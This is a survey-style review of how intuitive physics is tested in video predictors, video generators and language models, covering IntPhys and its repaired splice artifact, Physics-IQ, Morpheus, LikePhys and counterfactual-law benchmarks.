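People found the clips easy to judge. Each rater first watched ten possible videos to get used to the graphics, then rated others from "completely implausible" to "very plausible". The researchers took the majority verdict of three raters. Models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 did far worse.

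| | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |

Even these figures overstate the models' ability. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Choosing the best run will usually give a model that is only guessing a score a few points above 50%. For the held-out set, they ran each model once, with the settings that had worked best before.

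One model scored 98% on IntPhys but 54% on its successor, IntPhys 2. A large drop was no surprise, because Bordes and colleagues designed IntPhys 2 to be harder, with more realistic scenes and longer periods in which an object is hidden. But they also noticed that tiny differences between two renderings of the same scene, such as a drifting cloud, can affect a model's score, so they included a small set of repeated renderings to let other researchers check for this. In the original IntPhys, much fainter differences turned out to reveal the correct answer.

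### The splice

In November 2026, a team at Meta found that the impossible clips in the IntPhys benchmark contain an artifact of how they were made. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe the flaw in an appendix to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*. One of them, Emmanuel Dupoux, had helped create IntPhys.

For the items on object permanence, the makers rendered two possible clips of the same scene, for example one with a single object and one with two. They then joined the beginning of the first clip to the end of the second, so that one object goes out of sight behind a screen and two are there when the screen falls. The impossible event should be the only oddity in the video. But each rendering has its own faint noise, which changes a pixel by one or two levels on a scale of 255, so the noise also changes at the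 join. This can happen seconds before the screen falls, when the video has not yet shown anything impossible.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector to see how much the join reveals. It works in three steps.

- Find the first frame at which the two clips of a pair differ.
- Measure how much the still background changes at that frame in each clip.
- Label the clip with the larger change impossible.

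The detector does not model objects or motion, yet it scored 99.8%, missing only 12 of 6,480 pairs. In those 12, the two clips are identical or differ only in the last four frames, which none of the tested models read, so 99.8% is also the highest score these models could get.

A video predictor can benefit from the same cue without comparing clips. Its input includes the noise in the first frames, so when the noise switches, the prediction fits less well and S goes up. In the team's own predictor, AVJ-WM, the error jumped at the joins and not at the physical event. The encoder is supposed to discard trivial detail, so it is striking that it preserved a change of one or two grey levels.

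Grouping the clips in fours could not prevent this leak. Every frame of an impossible clip also occurs in a possible one, but the join is new, and it was detectable. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly found the altered balance sheets partly by their stray decimals.

To repair the benchmark, Villar-Corrales and colleagues compared each impossible clip with its possible twin and copied over the twin's pixel wherever the two differed by three levels or less. This keeps the noise continuous, so that only the visible event differs. The repaired version, IntPhys v1.1, has the same 6,480 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model's prediction error was higher on the impossible clip. L, H, g and G are model sizes, from smallest to largest.

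| | IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice detector | 99.8% | | |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 G | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 L | 70.3% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 g | 64.3% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| *Range expected from coin flips* | *48.8–51.2%* | *48.8–51.2%* | *45.7–54.3%* |

All five models that had scored above 90% on the original clips, three of them not in the table, fell to between 64% and 71%. V-JEPA 2 g's score did not fall, so it had apparently made no use of the splice. Its 64% on the original clips, which had looked poor for a large model, was a more accurate measure of its knowledge than the other models' higher scores were of theirs.

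The original V-JEPA has no score on v1.1, so it is unknown how much its 98% would drop. Every other model that scored so high did worse on v1.1, which suggests that V-JEPA's score would also fall substantially. The same doubt applies to Garrido and colleagues' comparison with people, which also used IntPhys clips. The splice does not affect the 66% on GRASP or the 62% on InfLevel.

After the repair, V-JEPA 2 H still picked the impossible clip in 83% of the pairs on continuity and 72% of those on permanence, compared with 53% of those in which an object changes shape. On InfLevel, V-JEPA 2.1 G reached 81% on continuity, while every model Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from chance on solidity and gravity. The conclusion about core knowledge may hold, but only for the rule that objects do not vanish or jump from place to place.

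### A ball that stops or falls

Even a clean benchmark does not show what causes a high prediction error. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev tested this in November 2026, in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, with a scene in which the same movement can be physically possible or impossible. A ball drops towards a platform that is either solid or has an opening in it, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. It should stop if the platform is solid and keep falling if there is an opening.

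The researchers rendered 256 versions with different ball sizes, colours and camera positions. They gave V-JEPA 2 G the first 12 of each clip's 48 frames, and it predicted the other 36. The last column shows the average error on the impossible clip minus the average error on the possible one, which should be positive.

| | Ball stops | Ball falls | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error | −0.0067 |
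| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error | +0.0069 |

The model had the higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If Hristov and colleagues had tested only the setting with the opening, they would have reported that the model treats a ball hanging in the air as unexpected. Averaging the two settings would have hidden the pattern, because the effects cancel out.

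One likely reason is that the ball is still falling when the prediction starts. The 12 frames cover one second, and the ball reaches the platform about a fifth of a second later. A predictor that continues the motion in those frames will be wrong whenever the ball stops. The researchers did not test this explanation. It would also account for scores near 50% on IntPhys 2, since a model that responds to an object's path and ignores the obstacle gets one pair right and the other wrong in every set of four.

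Hristov and colleagues then used the error to judge single clips, which is closer to how people might want to use it. Other researchers already use such scores to pick out physically plausible clips from the output of video generators. Hristov's team set a threshold on 24 separate versions of the scene and flagged every clip with an error above it.

| | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
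|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 54% | 100% | 27% |
| Opening | 99% | 38% | 81% |
| Both | 77% | 69% | 53.9% |

The detector flagged every ball that came to rest on a solid platform as impossible. Its balanced accuracy of 53.9% is slightly better than chance, but it flagged more than two thirds of ordinary events, which is too many false alarms for practical use.

The experiment used one family of scenes with a few colours and camera positions, and the threshold came from very few examples. A model could pass in other settings. But the experiment shows that a higher error should not be taken as evidence of a violation without checking the reverse case, in which the same movement is allowed.

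### Colour, and what the representations contain

Colour can also affect the score. Hristov and colleagues tested world models that predict the next image from images and an agent's actions. Giving the models the wrong action raised the error, as it should, but changing an object's colour in the outcome raised it more. For DINO-WM, in a task where an agent pushes a block, the colour change added about 16 times as much error as a wrong action that altered the picture by a similar amount.

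That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an object that suddenly changes colour breaks the rule of immutability, so a model's error ought to rise. A fairer control is to recolour the whole clip, which breaks no rule. When the researchers did this to videos of collisions, falling dominoes and objects pushed into water, V-JEPA 2 L's error fell slightly. With the falling ball, recolouring the whole clip did not change the pattern, and the fixed threshold reached 52.4%. Colour affects the score, but in this scene the ball's path had a larger effect.

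A model that scores low on a prediction-error test may still have information about the violation, because its encoder may represent the violation even if its predictor doesn't use it. To look for such information, researchers freeze the model and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that decides from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Hristov and colleagues trained probes to separate possible from impossible clips in IntPhys 2 and tested them on scenes the probes had not seen.

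| Source of the numbers | Possible or impossible? | Which of four colour versions? |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 G | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| VideoMAE2 G | 49.2% | 95.3% |
| Simple colour and motion statistics | 50.0% | 79.1% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *25%* |

V-JEPA 2's representations therefore hold some information about whether an event is possible, but not much that a simple classifier can use. On just the clips with their original colours, the probe scored 54.8%, and its lead over the simple statistics was within the margin of error. The test used only 57 scenes. A more complex classifier might find more, but it would then be harder to tell how much came from the model's representations and how much the classifier had learned itself.

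### Where in the clip the error arises

Most studies average the error over the entire picture, so a model can be marked correct because of a difference unrelated to the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible and computed a second score from those alone. They tested several V-JEPA models this way, including a small one they trained on video from cameras worn by infants and young children.

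At an early stage of that model's training, the two scores gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7%.

| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both scores correct | 47 |
| Only the whole-picture score correct | 19 |
| Only the local score correct | 24 |
| Neither correct | 60 |

The whole-picture score was right on 66 pairs, but on 19 of these the error at the violation gave the wrong answer. Neither score reached 50% at this stage, so these results mostly describe a model that had not learned the task. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs. Another small model, also trained on children's head-camera video, had a larger gap. It scored about 80% on continuity over the whole picture but 54% at the place where the violation happened, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the clip.

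Local scoring would be a sensible routine check on any benchmark of this kind. It would have excluded most of the flickering background in IntPhys, but not the noise inside the marked patches. It cannot help with the falling ball, where the error is in the right place but has the wrong sign.

### Frontier models on IntPhys 2

In early 2025, video predictors appeared to grasp simple physics and language models appeared not to. By November 2026, language models were ahead on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that their own predictors and the released V-JEPA models did no better than chance at choosing between two clips, while GPT-6 Astra scored 77.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.6% on the harder task of judging one clip at a time. About a year and a half earlier, the best language model in Bordes and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had scored 55.6%.

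They took those two figures from the AI Dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, intuitive physics is one of five skills in its vision ranking, and the center runs the tests itself and gives every model the same ones. The two scores can therefore be compared with each other. It is less clear how they compare with earlier results, because Bordes and colleagues found that models can be sensitive to the prompt and the number of frames.

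Even so, prompting alone cannot explain a rise of about 20 points. GPT-6 Astra remains 15 to 19 points behind people, depending on the set of clips used for comparison. A single accuracy figure also does not show whether the model misses violations or flags ordinary events as impossible.

Newer models may also have been trained on the clips, because the main set and its answers have been public since 2025. Meta FAIR, Meta's research lab, keeps the answers to the 344 held-out videos private, so its *Leaderboard* is the only place to get a score on them. A score there would settle whether the newest models have really improved this much.

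### Matching sight with sound

Another new test suggests that frontier models do better when the objects are familiar. In IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues released with the repaired IntPhys, a model matches a sound to one of two clips, or a clip to one of two sounds. The clips in a pair differ in one respect, such as two drum strikes instead of three. Across nine such tasks, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3%, compared with about 95% for people and 50% for guessing.

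Part of the gap may arise because some of the tested models receive only a few frames per second. When people watched the computer-generated clips at two frames per second, their accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were synchronised fell from 95% to 72%.

Frame rate cannot explain the results on material, however, because people could still tell what an object was made of at two frames per second. Gemini 4 Argon matched sound to material in 79.0% of real recordings but only 58.5% of computer-generated pairs in which only the material differed. People did slightly better on the generated pairs than on the real ones, so the generated pairs were not inherently harder. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suggest that the models recall how a recognised object usually sounds rather than work it out from the evidence in the clip. The drop in accuracy fits that explanation, but the generated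 clips may also have been less like the model's training data.

The hardest task is a version of the shell game. The model first watches cups being moved, each movement with its own sound, and then must work out from sounds alone where a hidden ball ended up. The order of the moves matters, so counting the sounds does not help. People were right 84.4% of the time, and no model did better than chance.

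## Physical laws in generated video

Video generators make clips, usually from a line of text, an opening frame or both, without being given the laws of motion. Most are diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise added to real videos during training. To make a new video, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step.

Researchers have three main ways to test a video model against physical laws. They can film a real event and compare the generated clip with the film. They can track the objects in the generated clip and calculate a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy. Or they can skip generation and test whether the model assigns a higher likelihood to a clip that obeys the laws than to a matched clip that breaks them.

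### Simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The videos showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls in a perfectly elastic collision, or a ball thrown sideways and falling. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames and compared them with the simulator's.

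For the rolling ball, the largest model in this comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. The simulator's own videos, measured the same way, have an error of 0.010, so the model was nearly perfect. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, and larger models and more videos did not reliably reduce this error. These errors also violate conservation laws. A rolling ball that changes speed with no force on it violates conservation of momentum, and only one pair of speeds after an elastic collision conserves both momentum and energy.

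Outside the range of their training data, the models seemed to copy the nearest training case. Models trained only on fast balls sped up slow ones. When the training set also included mirrored videos, in which the fast balls rolled the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the third frame. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a red square. The model turned the square into a ball. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, it kept the colour and changed the shape.

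More varied training data helped the model generate videos of new combinations of familiar objects. Each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding. People judged 67% of the model's clips of unseen combinations abnormal when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

These were small models from 2024, trained on videos of flat coloured shapes. Commercial generators train on far more varied footage, so fewer events fall outside the range of their training data. But the experiment shows why a realistic clip of a familiar event is weak evidence that a generator has learned a physical law.

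### Comparing a clip with film

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, WACV 2026) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests video generators on real events using 66 filmed experiments. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes before the duck should fall. The model receives a short text and either the last frame before the event or up to three seconds of film, and generates the next five seconds.

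Three of the four measures compare where things move, and the fourth compares pixels. The simplest divides the area where something moves in both clips by the area where something moves in either. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 squares of a grid and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and set the final score so that the second take gets 100.

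The version of VideoPoet that receives several frames scored 29.5, the highest of eight generators from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. A score can therefore be low because a model ignored an instruction.

Motamed and colleagues also reported that physical accuracy was unrelated to visual realism. They measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated clip and asking which was generated. Gemini chose wrongly most often on Sora's clips. Across the eight generators, the correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant. Without Sora, it would be about +0.2. Eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, though Sora's results show that a realistic generator can score badly on physics.

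The larger difficulty is that more than one outcome can obey physical laws, since a single frame of a ball in flight does not show its speed. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, applied the Physics-IQ measures to pairs of real recordings of the same kind of event with slightly different starting conditions. On the measure of where and when motion occurs, the overlap was 0.010 for thrown objects and 0.021 for collisions, compared with 0.535 for Physics-IQ's own pairs of takes. A generator that guessed a slightly different speed could therefore obey every law and still score close to zero.

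### A corrected benchmark

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) is an audit of the benchmark, with two of the original researchers as advisers. Of the 198 test items, 69 had unclear prompts. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but the brush rotated and the platform stood still. Another omitted the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck. In 59 items, the film contained movement unrelated to the experiment, and the measures rewarded generators for reproducing it.

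The team rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and scored each clip separately. The table compares the original procedure with the corrected one for six generators given a single frame.

| Generator | Original | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
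| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and it lost the most when the stray movement was removed. Sora 2's score doubled, mainly because the new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement.

On the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, to 12.7 in April 2026. This drop is larger than the gap between any two generators in the table. Sora 2's pixel error rose more than eightfold over the same period, as one would expect if the camera had started to move. The researchers repeated the test and confirmed the drop in score, but they do not explain it.

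Scores have since risen. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 for its own generator under the corrected procedure, the highest of 17 models on 16 September 2026. A second take of the same experiment would still score more than twice as high.

### Impossible events on request

Human raters can accept any outcome that obeys physical law, so a generated clip doesn't have to match one particular film. In *T2VPhysBench* (2025), three students rated clips from ten video generators from 2023 to 2025 against twelve laws, using seven prompts per law. A clip scored 1 if it fully obeyed the law, 0.5 if it had minor errors, 0.25 if it clearly broke the law and 0 if it did not show the intended behaviour.

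Wan 2.1 had the highest average, 0.42, and Stable Video Diffusion the lowest, 0.19. The researchers report that every model averaged below 0.60 on each group of laws, but their results include a 0.63 for Qingying on a group that covers springs, reflection, refraction and air flow. On the four conservation laws (energy, mass, momentum and angular momentum), scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so a typical clip clearly broke the law or did not show the event. Naming the law in the prompt rarely helped, and it lowered the score on Newton's first law from 0.12 to 0.

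The researchers then asked for impossible events, such as an apple in empty space that speeds up with no force on it. They concluded that models must rely on surface patterns, because they often break physical laws when told to. They also concluded that models do not understand impossible physics, because they score poorly even at breaking laws. If both obeying and failing to obey such a request count as evidence of ignorance, the test cannot detect knowledge.

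Drawing an impossible event on request is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the physics. An animator who understands gravity can draw a ball falling upwards, and has to know which way balls fall to do it. Writing a proof of a false theorem is different because it amounts to claiming that the theorem is true, whereas generating a clip of the accelerating apple doesn't amount to a claim about real apples. A more informative test would ask one generator for both the physically possible and the impossible version of an event and check whether the two clips differ as requested.

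### Computing a conserved quantity

Tragoudaras and colleagues built Morpheus, a benchmark that needs no matching film or rater. They recorded about 130 real experiments with systems such as falling balls, pendulums, springs and collisions, and used the opening frames as prompts. Software tracks the centre of each object through the generated clip and calculates its speed from the change in position. The researchers then compute quantities that should not change and score how steady they stay, from 0 to 1.

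For a falling ball, one conserved quantity is energy per kilogram, ½v² + gh, where v is speed, h is height and g is 9.8 m/s². In the table, one ball falls from rest at a height of 2 metres, and another falls at a steady 3 m/s.

| Time | Real fall: height | Real fall: energy per kg | Steady fall: height | Steady fall: energy per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 19.6 J | 2.00 m | 24.1 J |
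| 0.3 s | 1.56 m | 19.6 J | 1.10 m | 15.3 J |
| 0.6 s | 0.24 m | 19.6 J | 0.20 m | 6.5 J |

Both balls end up in almost the same place at the same time, and a viewer might accept either clip. But the second ball loses nearly three quarters of its energy with nothing to take it away.

A ball that hangs motionless in the air would pass this check, because its energy never changes. A forecaster can likewise pass a consistency check by answering 50% to every question. Some generators, such as LTX-Video and PyramidalFlow, produced many motionless clips. Morpheus therefore scores a clip 0 if nothing moves, or if objects vanish or multiply.

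A second score measures how well the path fits the equations of motion. Real recordings scored at least 0.90 on conserved quantities and 0.96 to 0.99 on the equations, and the filter discarded none of them. The best generator, a version of Wan 2.1, had a combined score of 0.66. It received both the first and the last frame, so it only had to fill in the middle. The best score was 0.59 among generators that received several opening frames and 0.50 among those that received one. In a check on 42 videos, Morpheus scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ratings of three human judges.

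This method comes closest of the three to checking an invariant directly, but it works only for solid objects that software can track, so it can't check whether poured water keeps its volume.

### Comparing likelihoods

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested what video generators had learned about physics without having them generate video. It used pairs of matched, rendered clips covering twelve kinds of event, including collisions, waving cloth, flowing water and moving shadows. In each pair, one clip obeys physics and the other contains a single violation, such as a ball that bounces too high. The test added the same noise to both clips and had the generator predict it. A smaller prediction error corresponds roughly to a higher likelihood, so the error should be smaller for the clip that obeys physics. The score is the percentage of pairs in which that clip did not have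 the smaller error, so lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

Twelve generators scored between 43.6% and 60.8%, and only four beat guessing by more than two percentage points. The generators had strong preferences that these averages don't show.

| Generator | Pendulum | Falling droplet | River | Waving cloth | All 12 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 21.7% | 40.0% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
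| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 13.3% | 15.0% | 64.0% | 34.3% | 43.8% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 65.0% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 81.4% | 49.8% |
| AnimateDiff | 51.7% | 63.3% | 44.0% | 78.6% | 60.8% |

Eight of the twelve generators rated the impossible clip of waving cloth as more likely in over three quarters of pairs. A model that knew nothing about cloth would score about 50%, so something else in those clips must have made them easier to predict. The success on pendulums could in principle have a similar cause.

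In *GEOPHYS* (June 2026), Internò, Pondaven and colleagues strengthen this doubt. They ran video frames through four image encoders that had never trained on video and measured how smoothly each encoder's representation changed from one frame to the next. When they combined the four encoders and picked the less smooth clip in each pair as the impossible one, they were right for 98.3% of LikePhys pairs. They claim only that violations in these benchmarks make the representations change less smoothly, not that the encoders represent physics. A future generator with an excellent LikePhys score may therefore have learned only that real videos change smoothly.

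The researchers also had the generator MAGI-1 produce several candidates for each Physics-IQ item and kept the one the same measure rated most plausible. This raised MAGI-1's score on the original benchmark from 50.0 to 64.5, so better clips were already among its candidates.

### What generators encode but do not show

A video generator might represent whether an event is physically possible and still produce impossible events. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for this information in three open generators, Wan (1.3B), CogVideoX (2B) and LTX (2B). They took possible and impossible clips from the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, ran the generation process backwards from each clip to noise, and recorded the model's internal activity along the way. They then trained linear probes, the simple classifiers described in the last section, to tell from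 this activity whether a clip was possible.

The probes for Wan were right on 81.3% of clips, compared with 71.4% for the best video predictor in the study, a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes given only the generator's compressed input video were right 50% of the time, so the generator must do the processing that makes the information readable. On LikePhys, a Wan model of the same size scored the lawful clip as more likely in only 52% of pairs. The two tests use different clips, so the comparison is not exact, but the results fit the idea that the model contains the information and that it has little effect on the model's likelihood scores.

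The result has a serious weakness, which became known only in November 2026. The impossible clips in the original IntPhys contain the splice described earlier, and a probe trained on labelled clips could learn to detect it. The 81.3% is an average over both benchmarks, so some of it may come from detecting the splice. InfLevel does not have this flaw, and on that benchmark too the generators' probes did about as well as the video predictors' probes, or better. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the generator, which may not use it when producing a video.

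### Models as referees

Many researchers use a vision-language model to judge whether generated clips obey physical laws, since human raters are slow and expensive. Motamed and colleagues decided against using one because the models were not sensitive enough to violations, and GPT-4o's near-chance score on IntPhys 2 supports that decision.

Tragoudaras and colleagues tested VideoPhy-2 AutoEval, a model trained to judge whether videos follow the laws of physics, on their real recordings and on clips generated from them. It should have passed nearly all the real recordings, but under its strict standard it passed 23.6% of them and 13.9% of the generated clips. It failed every real recording of a thrown object, a bouncing ball or a collision. It rated 82.8% of the generated clips of sliding books as physically correct, but only 40.0% of the real ones. Because its false-alarm rate is 76%, a low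 mark from it shows almost nothing about a clip.

Newer models are better judges, but even GPT-6 Astra's 77.4% on IntPhys 2 implies that it misjudged more than one clip in five. Suppose a judge is right about 77% of clips that obey physical laws and 77% of clips that break them. It would report violations in 23% of clips from a perfect generator, 28% from one that breaks a law in 10% of its clips, and 50% from one that breaks a law in half of them. The real difference between the last two is 40 points, but the judge would measure it as about 22.

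This problem does not affect the main scores in this section, which come from film, tracking software, human raters or the generators' own predictions. It does affect Physics-IQ's finding about realism, which relies on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It may also affect the Flip Test, described earlier. Recognising whether a box fell off a table is easier than judging whether its fall obeyed physical laws. But the researchers counted every disagreement between their two Gemini judges as a mistake by the generator, so the judges may have made some of those mistakes.

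## Invented laws of physics

A model that correctly predicts an ordinary collision may have reasoned from the conservation laws, or it may have seen many similar collisions in training. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the law. If force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma), a remembered textbook answer is wrong, and only a model that reasons from the new law gets it right. A scenario like this, with stated or shown laws that differ from the real ones, is called a counterfactual world. In a violation test the model should object to an impossible event, but in a counterfactual world it should accept the event and work out what else follows.

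The design goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which changed one convention in each of 11 tasks. In arithmetic, it changed the number base. In base 9, nine is written as 10, so 27 + 62 = 100, because the right column adds up to nine and so does the left column with the carried 1. GPT-4 and three other models from early 2023 did consistently worse on the changed tasks, and accuracy on two-digit sums sometimes fell from near perfect to near zero. The models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use 8 and 16, so these bases probably appear more often in training text.

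Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the new rule by asking a much simpler question under it, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered correctly, so its wrong sums did not come from overlooking the instruction.

### One cart in two worlds

Suppose a 2 kg cart on a frictionless track moves at 3 m/s while a force of 6 units pushes it forward. The force then doubles to 12 units and stops two seconds later.

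| Moment | Speed if F = mv | Speed if F = ma |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the force doubles | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Just after the force doubles | 6 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Two seconds later | 6 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Just after the force ends | 0 m/s | 15 m/s |

Under F = mv, force divided by mass gives the speed, so the cart jumps to 6 m/s and stays at that speed during the push. Under F = ma, the same division gives the acceleration, so the cart gains 6 m/s every second. When the push ends in the F = mv world, the cart stops immediately and its momentum drops to zero, so momentum is not conserved. In that world, F = mv must hold in every case instead.

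Different laws give different numbers, so a model's answers can show which law it used. For a cart that starts from rest under a steady push, doubling the time doubles the distance under F = mv and quadruples it under F = ma.

### Three worlds and four stages

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) tested whether models could find an invented law of physics for themselves and then use it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given five trials each in three worlds. One world obeys F = mv. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops when nobody is pushing it. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second, including a pendulum's swing, the temperature of a cup of water and a top's spin.

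Zhang gave each model 10 or 12 plain observations, such as that a block stops the instant the pull on it ends, but never stated the rules. Each model then worked through four stages.

- Induce: write a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
- Formulate: restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
- Predict: use the rules on five new situations.
- Review: look for mistakes in the earlier answers.

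Every stage ran in a new session and passed only its final text to the next. In the first stage, Zhang banned words such as "inertia" and "momentum" so that models could not rely on textbook vocabulary. A trial passed if the first three stages were all correct. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the rules also had to be concise and well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
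|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The F = mv total understates how well the models handled the physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials, but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or disorganised. Without the requirement on the list, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. Gemini mostly failed at the start. In four trials it inferred F = ma from observations that contradict it.

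Some failures in Aristotle's world are harder to interpret. In one trial, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in an airless chamber. Zhang marked this wrong because Aristotle held that a vacuum cannot exist. But none of the 12 observations involves an airless space, so a model could reason well from them and still give Claude's answer.

### Right direction, wrong amount

Zhang asked for four numerical predictions in each Decay World trial, 60 in all. All of them had the right direction of change, and 37 also had the right amount. In the other 23 (38%), Zhang found that the model had reverted to a relation from real physics, most often by applying the loss of 1% a second to energy.

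One question is about a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and spins for 100 seconds. If its spin falls by 1% a second, it ends at 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73. In real physics, the energy of a spinning object is proportional to the square of its spin, so if the energy falls by 1% a second, the spin falls by only about 0.5% a second and the flywheel ends at about 121. The observations rule out a 1% loss of energy, because one describes a top that slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, and losing energy at that rate would slow it only to about 78.

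The perfect score on direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because everything in Decay World shrinks and a model that always answered "less" would also have scored 60 out of 60. The wrong amounts may have more than one cause. The model failed to find the correct rule in 8 of the 15 trials, in half of those because it missed that a single rate applied to everything. It then based its predictions on whatever rule it had written. The 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world contained no such errors, but they required only doubling and halving.

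Models make similar mistakes in problems about the real world. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) reports that models working on research-level physics often change the given quantities or add assumptions, without saying so, until the problem fits a familiar pattern.

### Weak self-review and few trials

Thirty of the 45 trials contained a mistake in the first three stages. In 22 of those 30, the model reported no mistake when it reviewed its own work, and this share was at least two thirds in every world. During the review, the model saw its earlier answers but not the original observations, which made a wrong rule hard to detect, although it could still have noticed an inconsistent calculation.

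Five trials per model are too few to rank the models. If we treat the 15 trials in a world as one sample, 6 passes are consistent with a true pass rate from about 16% to 68%. Zhang therefore presents the results as a description of these trials.

Marking the answers was also difficult. Claude and GPT models judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. In the first round on Aristotle's world, the person sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes. In the first round on F = mv, the person sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12. Either judge alone would have marked many of the disputed answers incorrectly.

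### Collisions with altered outcomes

Zhang's worlds were made of text, while *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, September 2025) used videos of colliding cubes, cylinders and spheres to show vision-language models a new law. In a perfectly elastic, head-on collision, a moving object that hits a stationary one of equal mass should stop and pass on all its momentum. In one altered scenario, it continues at its original speed. In another, red objects pass through other objects, violating solidity. In a third, an object takes on the appearance of the one it hits, as if the first object had vanished.

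Each model first received example videos from one scenario, with a question and answer for each. It then saw the first frame of a new collision from the same scenario and chose one of four outcomes. Thirteen open models received three examples, and five commercial models received two because of limits on prompt length. The table shows how four of the commercial models did on lawful collisions and on two altered kinds.

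| Model | Lawful collision | Object keeps its speed | Red objects pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 92% | 71% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 36% | 38% | 30% |

Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 5%, so far below this that it must have favored a particular wrong answer, presumably the one that real physics predicts. A good score is not always evidence of learning. Models did well on a scenario in which objects start spinning after a head-on collision, but Sreekumar and Boddeti traced this to the models' tendency to predict, wrongly, that such objects would spin under real physics too.

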